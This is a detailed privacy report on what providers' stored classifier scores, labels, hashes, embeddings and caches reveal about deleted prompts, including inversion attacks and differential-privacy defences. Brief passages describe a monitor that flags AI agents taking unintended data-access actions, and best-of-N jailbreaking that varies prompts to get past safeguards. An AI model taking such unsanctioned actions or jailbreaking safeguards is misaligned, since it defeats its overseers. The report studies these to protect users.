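# What Safety Classifier Scores, Embeddings and Hashes Reveal About Deleted Prompts

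## What is left when a prompt is deleted

A prompt is the text, and sometimes the images or files, that a person sends to an AI model. Providers, the companies that run the large models, screen prompts and responses with safety classifiers, which are models that estimate whether a text falls into a prohibited or dangerous category, such as instructions for weapons. Providers also delete prompts, usually after a fixed number of days. Some business customers can get a stricter arrangement called zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store their prompts and responses after processing, with stated exceptions.

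Deleting a prompt removes its text, but it doesn't automatically remove what the provider's systems computed from that text, such as a score for how dangerous it looked or a fingerprint for spotting duplicates. A record computed from a prompt or response and kept separately from it is called a derived artefact. Some derived artefacts reveal almost nothing about the deleted words, but researchers have used others to rebuild short texts nearly word for word. Providers' terms rarely cover these artefacts in any detail, so readers have to piece together which ones survive and for how long.

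### From arrival to deletion

In an invented example, someone types into a counselling app, "My sister has stopped taking her lithium and keeps talking about the bridge. What do I say to her tonight?" The app's developer has no model of its own, so it sends the text to a provider through an API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's. The request includes the developer's account key and may include an identifier for the person typing. OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks* recommends sending a stable ID for each end user, ideally a hash (a scrambled digest) of an email address or internal user ID, so that OpenAI can block one abusive person without cutting off the whole app.

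The safety classifiers then score the text for each category, usually between 0 and 1, for example 0.83 for self-harm and 0.02 for violence. The system attaches a label for each category whose score is above a threshold. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes the same two outputs as the "type of harm and level of confidence" that Amazon's classifiers assign.

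Classifiers are one of several guardrails. OpenAI (2025) lists reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists among its own. A reasoning model can output an explanation of why it classified a prompt as dangerous, and hash-matching compares an uploaded image with a list of known illegal images.

Safety checks continue after the main model generates its answer. OpenAI sometimes holds back a streamed answer until extra checks finish, but other checks run later. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that reviews the reasoning and actions of AI agents (models that take actions, such as moving or deleting files) with a delay, so an agent may already have deleted files by the time the monitor flags it.

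Some checks span days. OpenAI's classifiers sort requests to GPT-5 and its successors by risk, and a customer that repeatedly crosses the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off access. Enforcing this rule requires some record of the earlier requests throughout that period. If their text has been deleted by then, the record has to be an artefact derived from it.

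At some point the provider deletes the sentence about the sister, either straight after the answer or some weeks later.

### What can outlast the text

The last column below separates what providers document from what it would merely make sense for them to keep.

| Derived artefact | Typical size | Purpose | Kept after the text has gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A few bytes | Triggers a block, a warning or a review | Documented |
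| Classifier score | About 4 bytes per category | Tracks repeated hits; lets staff adjust thresholds | Documented |
| Written rationale | A sentence to a paragraph | Explains a flag to a reviewer | Plausible only |
| Embedding | Roughly 3 to 12 kilobytes | Finds prompts with similar meaning | Plausible only, as a safety record |
| Text hash | 32 bytes for SHA-256 | Recognises repeated text | Documented, for short periods |
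| Image hash | Roughly 12 to 144 bytes | Matches images against lists of illegal ones | Matching documented; keeping the hash plausible only |
| Trained classifier | Often hundreds of megabytes or more | Screens later prompts | Documented for flagged consumer chats |

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text or image. A model called an encoder computes it, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The sentence about the sister is 106 bytes long, while an embedding of 1,536 numbers, a common length, takes up 6,144 bytes, nearly sixty times as much.

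A hash may be cryptographic or perceptual. A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, is a fixed-length digest that changes completely when the input changes at all. Removing a question mark from a prompt, for example, produces a hash with no visible relation to the old one. A perceptual hash gives similar-looking images similar values, so a cropped or recompressed copy of a known picture can still match. The usual examples are Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ.

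### Scores and labels on standard terms

OpenAI is the most explicit about its defaults. Its guide to API data controls, as it stood on 6 November 2026, describes abuse-monitoring logs that may hold the text a customer sends and receives, as well as "metadata derived from that customer content, such as classifier outputs". OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it is reasonably necessary to protect the service or a third party from harm. Here the text and the scores have the same time limit. The separate moderation endpoint, which developers call to get classifier scores for their own use, generates no abuse-monitoring logs.

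Anthropic has kept scores far longer than text. In 2024 it wrote, "For all products, we retain trust and safety classification scores for 7 years." At the time it deleted business customers' prompts within 28 days by default, so a score could be kept about ninety times as long as its prompt. The same sentence appears in Anthropic's undated *Data input controls and audit*, which gives the retention period for business customers' text as 30 days.

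An archived copy shows that by 22 October 2025 Anthropic had narrowed the wording so that the seven years applied to flagged chats, with inputs and outputs kept for up to two years and scores for up to seven. In June 2026 Anthropic attributed the flag to its "trust and safety classifiers". By July, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* still gave seven years but used the broader phrase "automated trust and safety systems", which could also cover tools other than classifiers, such as hash-matching.

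The score of a flagged consumer chat can therefore outlast its words by five years or more. The July text gives no retention period for the scores of unflagged chats. Anthropic probably no longer keeps those scores for seven years, since otherwise it had little reason to change the sentence, but this is a guess about its motive. When a user deletes an ordinary chat, Anthropic promises to remove the conversation from back-end storage within 30 days, but it promises nothing about the scores.

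Amazon's terms for Nova Forge models, which customers build on Amazon's own Nova models, allow "classifier metrics" to outlast the text they came from. AWS uses these metrics to identify violations and recurring behaviour, and may compile and share them in anonymised form, but does not store the user's input or the model's output. It does not say how long it keeps the metrics.

Microsoft and Google document how they handle text but not how they handle scores. In a description of the models it hosts on Azure, last revised on 3 October 2025, Microsoft writes that it may select a sample of a customer's prompts for review when its systems detect signs of abuse. AI models do the first review without storing the text, and human reviewers can open flagged text from a separate store. The only derived data Microsoft mentions keeping comes from its tests of models that customers have trained further,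 where it logs only whether the result was "deployable or not deployable". Filter results can also be added up into a score for each user. In March 2024 Microsoft (2024) described a report for administrators that identified abusive users by a "user-level abusive score".

According to its cloud documentation as of 23 November 2026, Google may log prompts for up to 90 days when its classifiers detect suspicious activity. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default, but those terms do not exempt them from the classifiers.

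### Scores and labels under zero data retention

Under Zero Data Retention (ZDR), OpenAI promises not to keep prompts or responses once it has processed a request (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). This promise may not cover classifier outputs. According to OpenAI's API guide, ZDR excludes "customer content" from the abuse-monitoring logs, but the guide lists metadata derived from that content as a separate part of the logs. Read literally, the exclusion removes customer content and leaves the metadata, including classifier outputs.

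A customer's lawyer could argue that the services agreement defines "customer content", perhaps widely enough to cover whatever OpenAI computes from a prompt. Elsewhere in the guide, OpenAI defines "system data" to include metadata that does not contain customer content. A bare category name might fit that definition, since it contains none of the customer's words. But the definition appears in a passage about where OpenAI stores data, and its examples don't include classifier outputs, so it doesn't settle whether they are customer content. If category names do count as system data, OpenAI may store them outside the region that the customer has chosen for its content.

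The software is better evidence than the wording. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists the fields of the record that a developer can fetch after the misalignment monitor raises a flag:

- an ID and the time
- one of four categories, such as possible unintended data access
- the model
- the numbers of the request and the response
- whether the system registered a block
- a "reason", which is null for ZDR requests

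So alerts exist for ZDR requests, and since a developer fetches them after the event, OpenAI must store them for some time. Blanking the reason removes very little, because OpenAI derives that text from the category, which stays filled in. In OpenAI's own example, the category for unintended data access comes with the reason "Potentially unintended data access."

This evidence is limited because the alerts come from a monitor for agents, and OpenAI doesn't document how long it keeps them. Still, its August 2026 announcement of a newer system, in which customers can hold the stored text themselves, supports the same conclusion. Staff will see only an alert's category and severity, which OpenAI likens to the signal it already gets from its existing safety systems. The literal reading therefore seems right that ZDR at OpenAI keeps the text out of the logs but lets at least some labels through.

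As of September 2026, Anthropic writes in its article on ZDR agreements that it "still retains User Safety classifier results in order to enforce our Usage Policy". It does not limit this to flagged requests or give a retention period. The seven-year period covered all products in 2024, but the narrower wording that followed is in an article about consumer accounts. A business customer with ZDR therefore can't tell from either wording whether Anthropic keeps the results for a month or for seven years.

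The text of a prompt may also be kept. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as of 25 November 2026, the company may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, even under zero data retention (ZDR). Providers make further exceptions for images that appear to show child abuse and, in some cases, for prompts to their most capable models, which Anthropic keeps for 30 days.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer their own versions. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models from several companies, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for keeping classifier-flagged traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days, unless the customer has obtained full ZDR. Under the strictest setting in AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock writes no "request or response data" to durable storage, but Amazon doesn't say whether that includes a classifier's confidence score for a request.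 Microsoft lets approved customers switch off both prompt storage and human review, but automated review may continue, and Microsoft may limit a customer's access if that review finds "severe or recurring abuse". Identifying recurring abuse would need some kind of tally, which Microsoft doesn't describe. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists the features a customer must turn off to reach zero retention. It doesn't mention classifier scores, either as something Google keeps or as something a customer can disable.

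### Hashes, caches, embeddings and trained classifiers

Text hashes appear in the documentation mainly because of prompt caching. Many requests open with the same long passage, such as a developer's standing instructions, and the provider uses a hash to recognise the passage so that it doesn't have to process it again each time. In June 2026 Anthropic described this as storing "non-text, hashed representations of prompts". According to its more exact November text, Anthropic holds cryptographic hashes in memory for the life of the cache, deletes them promptly afterwards, and treats the feature as compatible with ZDR. A related diagnostic tool briefly keeps a "fingerprint" of hashes and estimated counts of tokens, the word fragments that models process.

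The cache also holds key-value representations, which are intermediate numbers the model computes for each token as it processes text. They are much larger than a hash, commonly taking up tens or hundreds of kilobytes per token. A model can resume from them as though it had just read the passage, so they must contain most of the passage's information. Anthropic keeps them in memory with the hashes. OpenAI may store them, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model. On supported models, Google by default writes them to durable storage when memory runs short, also encrypted and for up to 24 hours. Customers whose policies forbid storage at rest have to turn this off.

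Some derived artefacts are plain text. When a customer lets Gemini consult Google Search, the system derives search queries from the user's prompt. Google keeps these queries for up to three days, detached from the customer's identity, and the customer can't disable this. For the prompt about the sister, the query might be "stopped lithium suicidal what to say", which reveals nearly everything in the prompt.

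Only Google documents a text fingerprint made for safety purposes. For its Frontier Models, which so far include only one version of Gemini 4, Google runs automated processing to create "anonymized shingles" and analyse patterns of use. Google doesn't define the term, but in text processing, shingles are short overlapping runs of words or characters ("my sister has", "sister has stopped", "has stopped taking"). Systems often hash and count them to measure how much text two documents share. The prompt logs for these models stay in the customer's own environment for up to 30 days. Google doesn't say whether the same limit applies to the shingles.

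No provider covered in this report documents keeping embeddings of prompts as a safety record. Customers do store embeddings in search databases, which OpenAI, for one, holds until the customer deletes them, but these aren't left over from safety screening. Some provider may still keep embeddings from screening, though this is only an inference from how useful they would be. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Cryptographic hashes wouldn't show that the variations are related, but embeddings would, which might well appeal to a provider under pressure not to keep text.

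Amazon and OpenAI both document hash-matching, which involves computing a hash for each image they check. Neither documents what happens to the hash when there is no match.

A classifier trained on a prompt also remains after the prompt is deleted. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to use flagged conversations for "training models for use by our Trust and Safety team", whether or not the user had agreed to training. A later clause, reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in terms of service, extends this to model improvement and AI safety research, even for users who have opted out. Deleting a prompt does not undo this training. Anthropic tells users in its consumer article that if they switch off the training setting, their data will still be part of models it has already trained.

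### Four kinds of disclosure, and who might attempt them

Someone who holds one of these records, and not the prompt, might learn four different things from it.

- Reconstruction means recovering the deleted input, or most of its wording, from the artefact. Here it would mean getting back the sentence about the lithium and the bridge.
- Confirmation means checking whether a guessed input is the deleted one, by computing the guess's artefact and comparing. A relative who suspects what was typed could hash the suspected sentence and look for a match, though with a cryptographic hash every comma has to be right.
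- Linkage means tying an artefact to a person, an account or another artefact. A stable user ID puts tonight's score in the same row as last month's.
- Attribute inference means learning a fact about the input or its author, such as a health condition, without recovering the text. A self-harm label beside an account name tells its holder something sensitive with no attack at all.

What an attacker can do with these records depends a good deal on what else they have. The provider's own staff are best placed, since the company has the records, the classifiers and encoders that produced them, and the customer database. Providers do restrict this access. For the conversations it keeps from its most capable models, Anthropic limits human review to a small set of approved reviewers and records every access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Those controls are described for conversations,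 and a table of scores may get less protection because it looks less sensitive.

An intruder gets whatever was in the system they broke into, which may be the artefacts without the account names, or without the model that made them. It is often easy to get access to the model, because many encoders are open to anyone with an API key. A court or an investigating authority usually has a name already and can order the provider to search for it with the provider's own tools.

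Business partners are the least obvious group. An older version of AWS's Bedrock terms let it share anonymised classifier metrics with the outside companies whose models it hosted. The app's developer is also a partner, and may hold the most. OpenAI suggests developers use the request and response numbers in a safety alert to find the affected work in their own records. The counselling app's records may well include the sentence about the sister long after the provider has deleted its copy.

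## How much a retained record can reveal

Information theory measures in bits how much a record can disclose. One bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so each extra bit halves the number of possibilities left. The entropy of a variable, written H, is the average number of bits needed to determine its value. Identifying one prompt among a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits.

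Let X be the deleted prompt and A the artefact that a provider kept. The information that A carries about X is

I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A) = H(A) − H(A|X)

H(X|A) is the uncertainty about the prompt that remains after someone sees the artefact. In the right-hand form, H(A|X) can't be negative, so the artefact can't carry more information about the prompt than its own entropy, which can't exceed the artefact's length in bits. By the same reasoning, it can't carry more than the entropy of the prompt.

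No later computation can raise this limit. By the data processing inequality, applying any function to data cannot increase its mutual information with something else (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*). If a provider kept an 8-bit score, an attacker with a much better model still gets at most 8 bits about the prompt from it. The attacker may well have other information, though, which the limit doesn't cover.

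### Nominal sizes and the entropy of English

A record's nominal size is the number of bits it takes up. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) gives the sizes of the three image hashes below, including Apple's NeuralHash.

| Record | Nominal bits | What the bits are |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no label | 1 | Flagged or not |
| NeuralHash | 96 | Which side of 96 planes an image's 128-number vector falls on |
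| PDQ | 256 | Whether each of 256 measurements of the image is above the median |
| SHA-256 | 256 | A cryptographic digest |
| PhotoDNA | 1,152 | 144 numbers of 8 bits each |
| Embedding | 49,152 | 1,536 numbers of 32 bits each |

English text has low entropy because much of it is predictable. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon had a person guess passages one letter at a time and counted the guesses. From the counts he calculated that literary English carries about one bit per letter, with bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits once the reader has about 100 letters of context. The opening of a text carries more bits per letter because the reader has little context to predict from. Shannon's lower and upper bounds for the first fifteen characters add up to 23 and 37 bits.

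By Shannon's figures, the first 15 characters of the counselling prompt about the sister contain 23 to 37 bits and the other 91 contain 0.6 to 2.1 bits each, for a total of roughly 80 to 230 bits. The range is rough because Shannon took his text from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and ignored punctuation and capitals.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the guessing game with four language models in place of a person. A model gives each possible next token a probability P, and recording the token that actually comes next takes −log₂ P bits. The average number of bits per token is an upper limit on the entropy of the text, and dividing it by the number of characters per token (between four and five) gives bits per character. With 100 characters of context, the models' results were within Shannon's bounds, but they kept falling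 as the context grew to about 10,000 characters. On one interpretation of the data, the entropy deep into a long text is less than half a bit per character.

The sentence about the sister contains 80 to 230 bits of information, so a SHA-256 hash is probably long enough to encode all of it. An embedding could hold that much hundreds of times over, but it can't hold more information about the sentence than the sentence contains. A label is too small to encode even one word.

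### Effective bits

Many records are less useful for checking guesses about a deleted prompt than their nominal size suggests. A record has b effective bits if a wrong guess has a 1 in 2^b chance of matching it. It has fewer effective bits than its nominal size when some values are much more common than others, when the bits depend on each other, or when the system accepts near matches.

The first problem is severe for classifier scores. Suppose a provider rounds its self-harm score to two decimal places, giving 101 possible values. If nine in ten prompts score 0.00 and the rest are spread evenly over the other 100 values, the score carries only about 1.1 bits of information on average, although the software may use 32 bits to store it.

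The information a score reveals, called its surprisal, varies widely around the average. A score of 0.00 reveals 0.15 bits, while a score of 0.83, which only one prompt in a thousand gets, reveals about 10. The digital-rights group EFF applied the same calculation to the line of text a web browser sends to identify itself. That line carries about 10.5 bits on average, so only about one in 1,500 other internet users would share a given person's. Averages are a particular problem when an attacker has a single record, so *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) rejects mutual information, which is an average, as the measure of leakage in that case. Among deleted prompts, the flagged ones lose the most privacy, and providers also have the most reason to keep their scores.

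If an image hash had n independent, evenly balanced bits, the share of bits that differ between two unrelated images would have a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) reports standard deviations of 0.060 for NeuralHash and 0.032 for PDQ, which correspond to about 69 and 243 independent bits.

The effective number of bits is lower still for photographs of faces. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel computed NeuralHash values for 202,599 pictures of celebrities and found 12 collisions between pictures that looked different. Those pictures form about 20.5 billion pairs, so one pair in 1.7 billion collided, about the rate expected from a 31-bit hash. The same number of pictures without people gave no collisions. Systems compare PhotoDNA hashes by distance, and at one commonly suggested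 threshold, 32 pairs of the face pictures counted as matches. At that rate, PhotoDNA's 1,152 bits distinguish faces about as well as a 29-bit hash would.

The number of effective bits depends on the record, the matching rule and the set of candidates. An attacker whose candidates are all variations on one sentence gets fewer effective bits from a score than one whose candidates cover many subjects, because similar sentences tend to get similar scores.

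### Why size alone decides little

A SHA-256 hash and an embedding of the sentence about the sister may both carry nearly all of its information in the technical sense, but in practice they differ greatly in how much they reveal.

Information theory ignores the cost of computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a standard cipher, where the public key is known. With unlimited computing power anyone could work out the message, so the encrypted version carries as much information as the original, yet nobody can read it. Their alternative, usable information, counts only what a limited attacker can extract. It compares how well the best predictor from a permitted set does with the record and without it:

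I_V(A→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|A)

Here V is the set of predictors the attacker can run, and H_V is the average log loss, in bits, of the best predictor in V. By this measure, Xu and colleagues estimate that the encrypted message contains about zero usable information. Decrypting the message increases its usable information, so the data processing inequality doesn't hold for this measure.

A cryptographic hash, like an encrypted message, can contain enough information to determine a prompt without making it easy to recover. There are far fewer plausible short prompts than the 2^256 possible SHA-256 values, so in practice each prompt has its own hash, and an attacker can confirm a correct guess by checking that its hash matches. A wrong guess gives no indication of how close it was, so the attacker has to try whole candidates one by one, which works when the list of plausible prompts is short.

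A guess that is close to the deleted prompt has an embedding close to the stored one, so an attacker can use the embedding to improve the guess. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained one model to make a first guess from an embedding and a second to correct it. The attack embeds each guess, compares the result with the target and revises the text, stopping when the match no longer improves. With up to five corrections, it exactly recovered 24.5% of general instructions 60 to 80 characters long from one OpenAI model's embeddings, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing.

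### Confirming a guess

When an attacker tests N candidates against a record with b effective bits, the number of wrong candidates that still match is about

N / 2^b

If an attacker has a list of one million candidate prompts, a single score with 4 effective bits of information narrows it to 1,000,000 / 16, or about 62,500. With 20 bits, about one wrong candidate would be expected to match. A set of scores across many categories with 40 effective bits leaves roughly one chance in a million that even one wrong candidate matches. If the true prompt isn't on the list, an attacker with 40 bits will usually find no match and so learn that it isn't there.

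Bits from several records add up only if the records are independent. A classifier's scores for self-harm and for suicidal intent will rise and fall together, so the second score adds much less information than it would alone. The same problem arises with personal details. In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, Cook calculates that an American's zip code, sex and date of birth total 29.7 bits, slightly more than the 28 to 29 bits needed to number the whole US population. Cook warns that the sum relies on several assumptions of independence. The estimate is still reasonably good, since the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that these three facts identified 87% of Americans.

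### What the attacker already knew

The surviving candidates are rarely equally likely. Bayes' rule shows how a record should change the attacker's belief in a particular prompt x:

P(x|a) = P(a|x) · P(x) / P(a)

P(x) is the prior, the probability the attacker gave prompt x before seeing the artefact a, and P(x|a) is the posterior, the probability afterwards. The rule is easier to use with odds. If the true prompt always produces the recorded value and a wrong one produces it with probability 1/2^b, a match multiplies the odds that x is the true prompt by 2^b.

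Suppose two people hold the same 4-bit score and both test the sentence about the sister. A match multiplies the odds by 16 for both. A relative who already thought there was an even chance that the user typed this sentence goes from 1:1 to 16:1, or 94%. A stranger who picked the sentence from a list of a million goes from one in a million to one in 62,500, which is too unlikely to act on.

The score accounts for only half of the relative's 94% certainty, since the other half was there before. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) argues that a data holder deciding whether to release something should look at the change from prior to posterior, because a negligible change means negligible extra risk.

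The change also has a limit that holds for any prior. *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems* (2015) measures an attacker's chance of guessing a secret in one try, before and after seeing an output. If a record has at most 2^b possible values, that chance can grow at most 2^b-fold on average, because the chance that the record takes a given value and the attacker guesses correctly is never higher than the chance that the best blind guess is correct. A yes/no label can therefore at most double it. A rare value can reveal much more than the average suggests. If one prompt in a hundred gets a self-harm label, a "yes" can multiply the probability of some guess by up to a hundred, while a "no" changes almost nothing.

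### Differential privacy

Ideally, nobody could learn anything about a person from a record that they couldn't have learned without it. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed this goal for databases in 1977, but Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* that it is impossible in general. Her alternative limits how much one input can affect the output.

Let M be a process that turns a prompt into a record with some randomness added. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two prompts x and x′ and any set S of possible records,

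Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less the record depends on which prompt went in, and at ε = 0 it doesn't depend on the prompt at all. In the more common version for databases, x and x′ are two databases that differ in one entry.

By Bayes' rule, the formula means that seeing the record can multiply the odds between any two prompts by at most e^ε. *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (2019) derives an upper bound on the posterior probability. For two prompts one step apart and a prior p, the bound is 1 / (1 + e^(−ε)(1 − p)/p). At ε = 1, the relative, starting at 50%, can reach at most 73%. At ε = 10 the bound is 99.995%, which is almost no protection. The bound doesn't depend on the attacker's computing power, unlike the protection a hash gives.

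A record can be small without being differentially private. *A Graph Symmetrisation Bound on Channel Information Leakage under Blowfish Privacy* (2020) notes that differential privacy implies a cap on leakage, but that the converse doesn't hold. An ordinary yes-or-no self-harm label leaks at most one bit, but it isn't differentially private for any ε, because some prompts always produce a "yes" and others never do.

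A provider could limit what a stored label reveals by randomly storing the true label three times out of four and the opposite label otherwise. A given label is then three times as likely to be stored when it is true as when it is false, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If 100 prompts in 10,000 deserve the self-harm label, the noisy records contain 75 correct flags and 2,475 false ones. The provider could still estimate how common self-harm prompts are, but it couldn't sensibly act on any single flag. Researchers have also tried adding noise to embeddings, with a similar trade-off between privacy and usefulness.

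A differential privacy guarantee depends as much on what counts as "one input" as on ε. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines event-level privacy in terms of databases that differ in a single event, such as one transaction. For safety records, the event would be one prompt. A person-level guarantee covers all the data associated with one person, as OpenDP's *The Local Model* explains.

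A guarantee for each prompt protects a person less as they send more prompts, because the values of ε add up. Someone whose ten prompts each leave a noisy label at ε = 1.1 has a combined ε of about 11, which allows an attacker's odds to change by a factor of nearly 60,000. With ten labels, the attacker can largely average out the noise, since seven or eight flags suggest that all ten prompts were genuinely flagged, and two or three suggest that none were. A provider that cuts off customers for repeated high-risk requests must be able to see the same pattern, so it can't offer a strong person-level guarantee on the records it uses for that rule.

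## Classifier scores, labels and written rationales

A safety classifier's output can be as small as one bit or as long as a paragraph. The table lists the kinds of output from least to most informative, with what someone could learn from each after the provider has deleted the prompt.

| Output kept | Reconstruction | Confirmation of a guess | Attribute inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no flag | None | Rules out guesses that would get the other answer | The classifier objected to something |
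| One label or score | None | Weak if rounded | The subject, and how strongly the text matched it |
| Scores for 13 categories | Unlikely beyond the subject | Weak if rounded, possibly strong if not | The subject, and sometimes whom the text is about |
| Score for every token | Possible in principle | Probably strong if unrounded | The text's length and where the sensitive part falls |
| Written rationale or summary | Often the substance, sometimes the wording | Possible just by reading it | Anything the text mentions |

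No published study appears to have attacked stored moderation scores directly, so the table's entries for scores rest on arithmetic and on experiments with much richer outputs.

### When the label is the disclosure

The holder of a flag learns very little from it without a category, but most classifiers also name one. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier that returns a verdict, a main policy category and its confidence in that category, so that an application can block a hacking request outright and send a borderline request for legal advice to a reviewer. The classifier in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) sorts prompts into safe, controversial and unsafe, and has nine categories of harm. If it assigns one category to each controversial or unsafe prompt, there are 19 possible labels. Each label then carries at most a little over 4 bits of information, far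 too little to reconstruct a sentence.

The category a classifier assigns is often sensitive in itself, so nobody needs to reconstruct the deleted prompt to learn something private. Suppose a counselling app logs the row "self-harm, 0.93, 4 March" for an account in the user's own name. An employer, an insurer or a spouse in a custody dispute who obtains that row learns that the user was writing about self-harm that day, without needing the classifier, a list of guessed prompts or any technical skill. The law may treat the row as health data, and several such rows on one account reveal more than one does. Other categories are sensitive for other reasons. Qwen3Guard has a category for "politically sensitive topics", which covers false information about government actions, and such a label could endanger a user in a country that punishes dissent.

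A classifier's label can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that its moderation model has an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.841 for self-harm and 0.637 for threatening harassment, where 1 means that the model ranks every true case above every other text. Mistakes matter most for rare categories. Suppose one message in 200 is really about self-harm, and a classifier catches 80% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 10,000 messages it makes 40 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so roughly seven in ten of its self-harm labels are false.

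Classifiers also produce false labels in practice. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) looked for groups of harmless conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged, and found people asking for help with their CVs, programmers asking about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players listing their characters' combat statistics. A provider that deletes the text but keeps the label also deletes the evidence that could show the label is wrong.

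Even an accurate label may mislead readers about who is at risk. The prompt about the sister is about self-harm, but the user isn't the one in danger. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its moderation service, has a general self-harm category and a separate one, "self-harm/intent", for text in which the speaker expresses that they are harming themselves or intend to. A careful reader who sees a high general score and a low intent score might conclude that the user was worried about someone else. A reader who sees only "self-harm, 0.93" will probably assume that the user was at risk. The intent score reveals more about the prompt, but it also makes this damaging mistake less likely.

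### Thirteen scores

OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns a yes/no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. These cover harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence, including subtypes. OpenAI's guide suggests that developers use the category results for logging and audit trails, so some scores will be stored in developers' own databases, regardless of what OpenAI keeps. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety instead assigns severity levels, which hold less information than a score with many decimal places.

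How much 13 scores reveal depends heavily on rounding. The guide prints the scores for a frame from a war film. Violence gets 0.8599265510337075, graphic violence gets about 0.377, and the other 11 scores are all below 0.003. Rounded to two decimal places, those 11 become 0.00, leaving only 0.86 and 0.38. Two such numbers have about 10,000 possible combinations, or 13 bits, but they carry less information than that because violence and graphic violence tend to rise together. With the same rounding, a recipe request and a tax question would probably both score 0.00 in every category.

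The same 13 scores take up 832 bits when stored unrounded as 64-bit numbers, several times the 80 to 230 bits of information in the sentence about the sister. Tiny scores matter because the scores of two harmless prompts might differ only in whether the hate score is 0.00000032 or 0.00000041. It is unknown how many of the 832 bits carry usable information about the prompt. That depends on the precision of the classifier's internal arithmetic, and small numerical differences between runs may make the last digits useless.

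Someone with unrounded scores could use them to confirm a guess at the prompt. The moderation endpoint is free, so a relative with an API key could submit the suspected sentence and compare all 13 numbers. If the numbers matched to four or five significant digits, the guess would very likely be right. Unlike a cryptographic hash, the scores would probably also be close when the guess was nearly right, which would help the relative adjust the wording.

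This comparison only works with the version of the classifier that produced the scores. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the endpoint's model and warns that policies relying on its scores may need recalibrating. But in June 2026 it still described the version dated September 2024 as the endpoint's model, so an attacker could probably have reproduced scores from more than a year earlier. Only a provider's staff, or an authority that can give them orders, could run the comparison with the classifiers the provider uses for its own abuse monitoring.

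Some fields in the record reveal facts unrelated to harm. OpenAI's results include the type of input, text or image, that each category score applies to, so someone reading an old row could tell that the deleted prompt contained an image.

### Inversion from faces to prompts

Working backwards from a classifier's output began in medicine, when Matt Fredrikson and colleagues inferred genetic information about patients from a model for personalised medicine. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) extended the method to the confidence values that commercial prediction services return, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. They could estimate whether someone who had answered a lifestyle survey had admitted to cheating on their partner. They could also produce a recognisable picture of a person's face from their name and access to a face-recognition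 model.

Both attacks targeted people whose data had trained the model, not inputs it scored later. The face attack also worked because a face-recognition model has one category per person, so an image that scores highly for "Alice" looks like Alice. A self-harm category covers a huge number of messages by different people, so searching for a text that scores 0.93 would yield a typical self-harm message, which needn't resemble the deleted one. *Text Revealer* (Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar, 2022) reconstructed private texts from text classifiers, but these texts also came from the training data. This result matters more to a provider that trains classifiers on flagged chats than to one that only stores scores.

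*Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (2019) is closer to the problem of stored scores. Its attacker trains a second model to reconstruct a particular input from part of a classifier's output for it. To apply this to moderation scores, an attacker would run millions of public prompts through the classifier, record the scores, and train a model to predict each prompt from its scores.

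Researchers have done this with language models instead of classifiers, using the probabilities that a model gives each possible next token. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) collected more than two million prompts and gave them to Llama 2, an open model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They recorded all 32,000 next-token probabilities for each prompt, then trained a smaller model to predict prompts of up to 64 tokens from these probabilities alone.

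Their model recovered 27% of held-out prompts word for word. A version trained on Llama 2's written answers instead of its probabilities recovered none exactly. Failed recoveries were often still informative. A question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men* came back as a question about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. An attacker would have learned the kind of question but none of the correct names.

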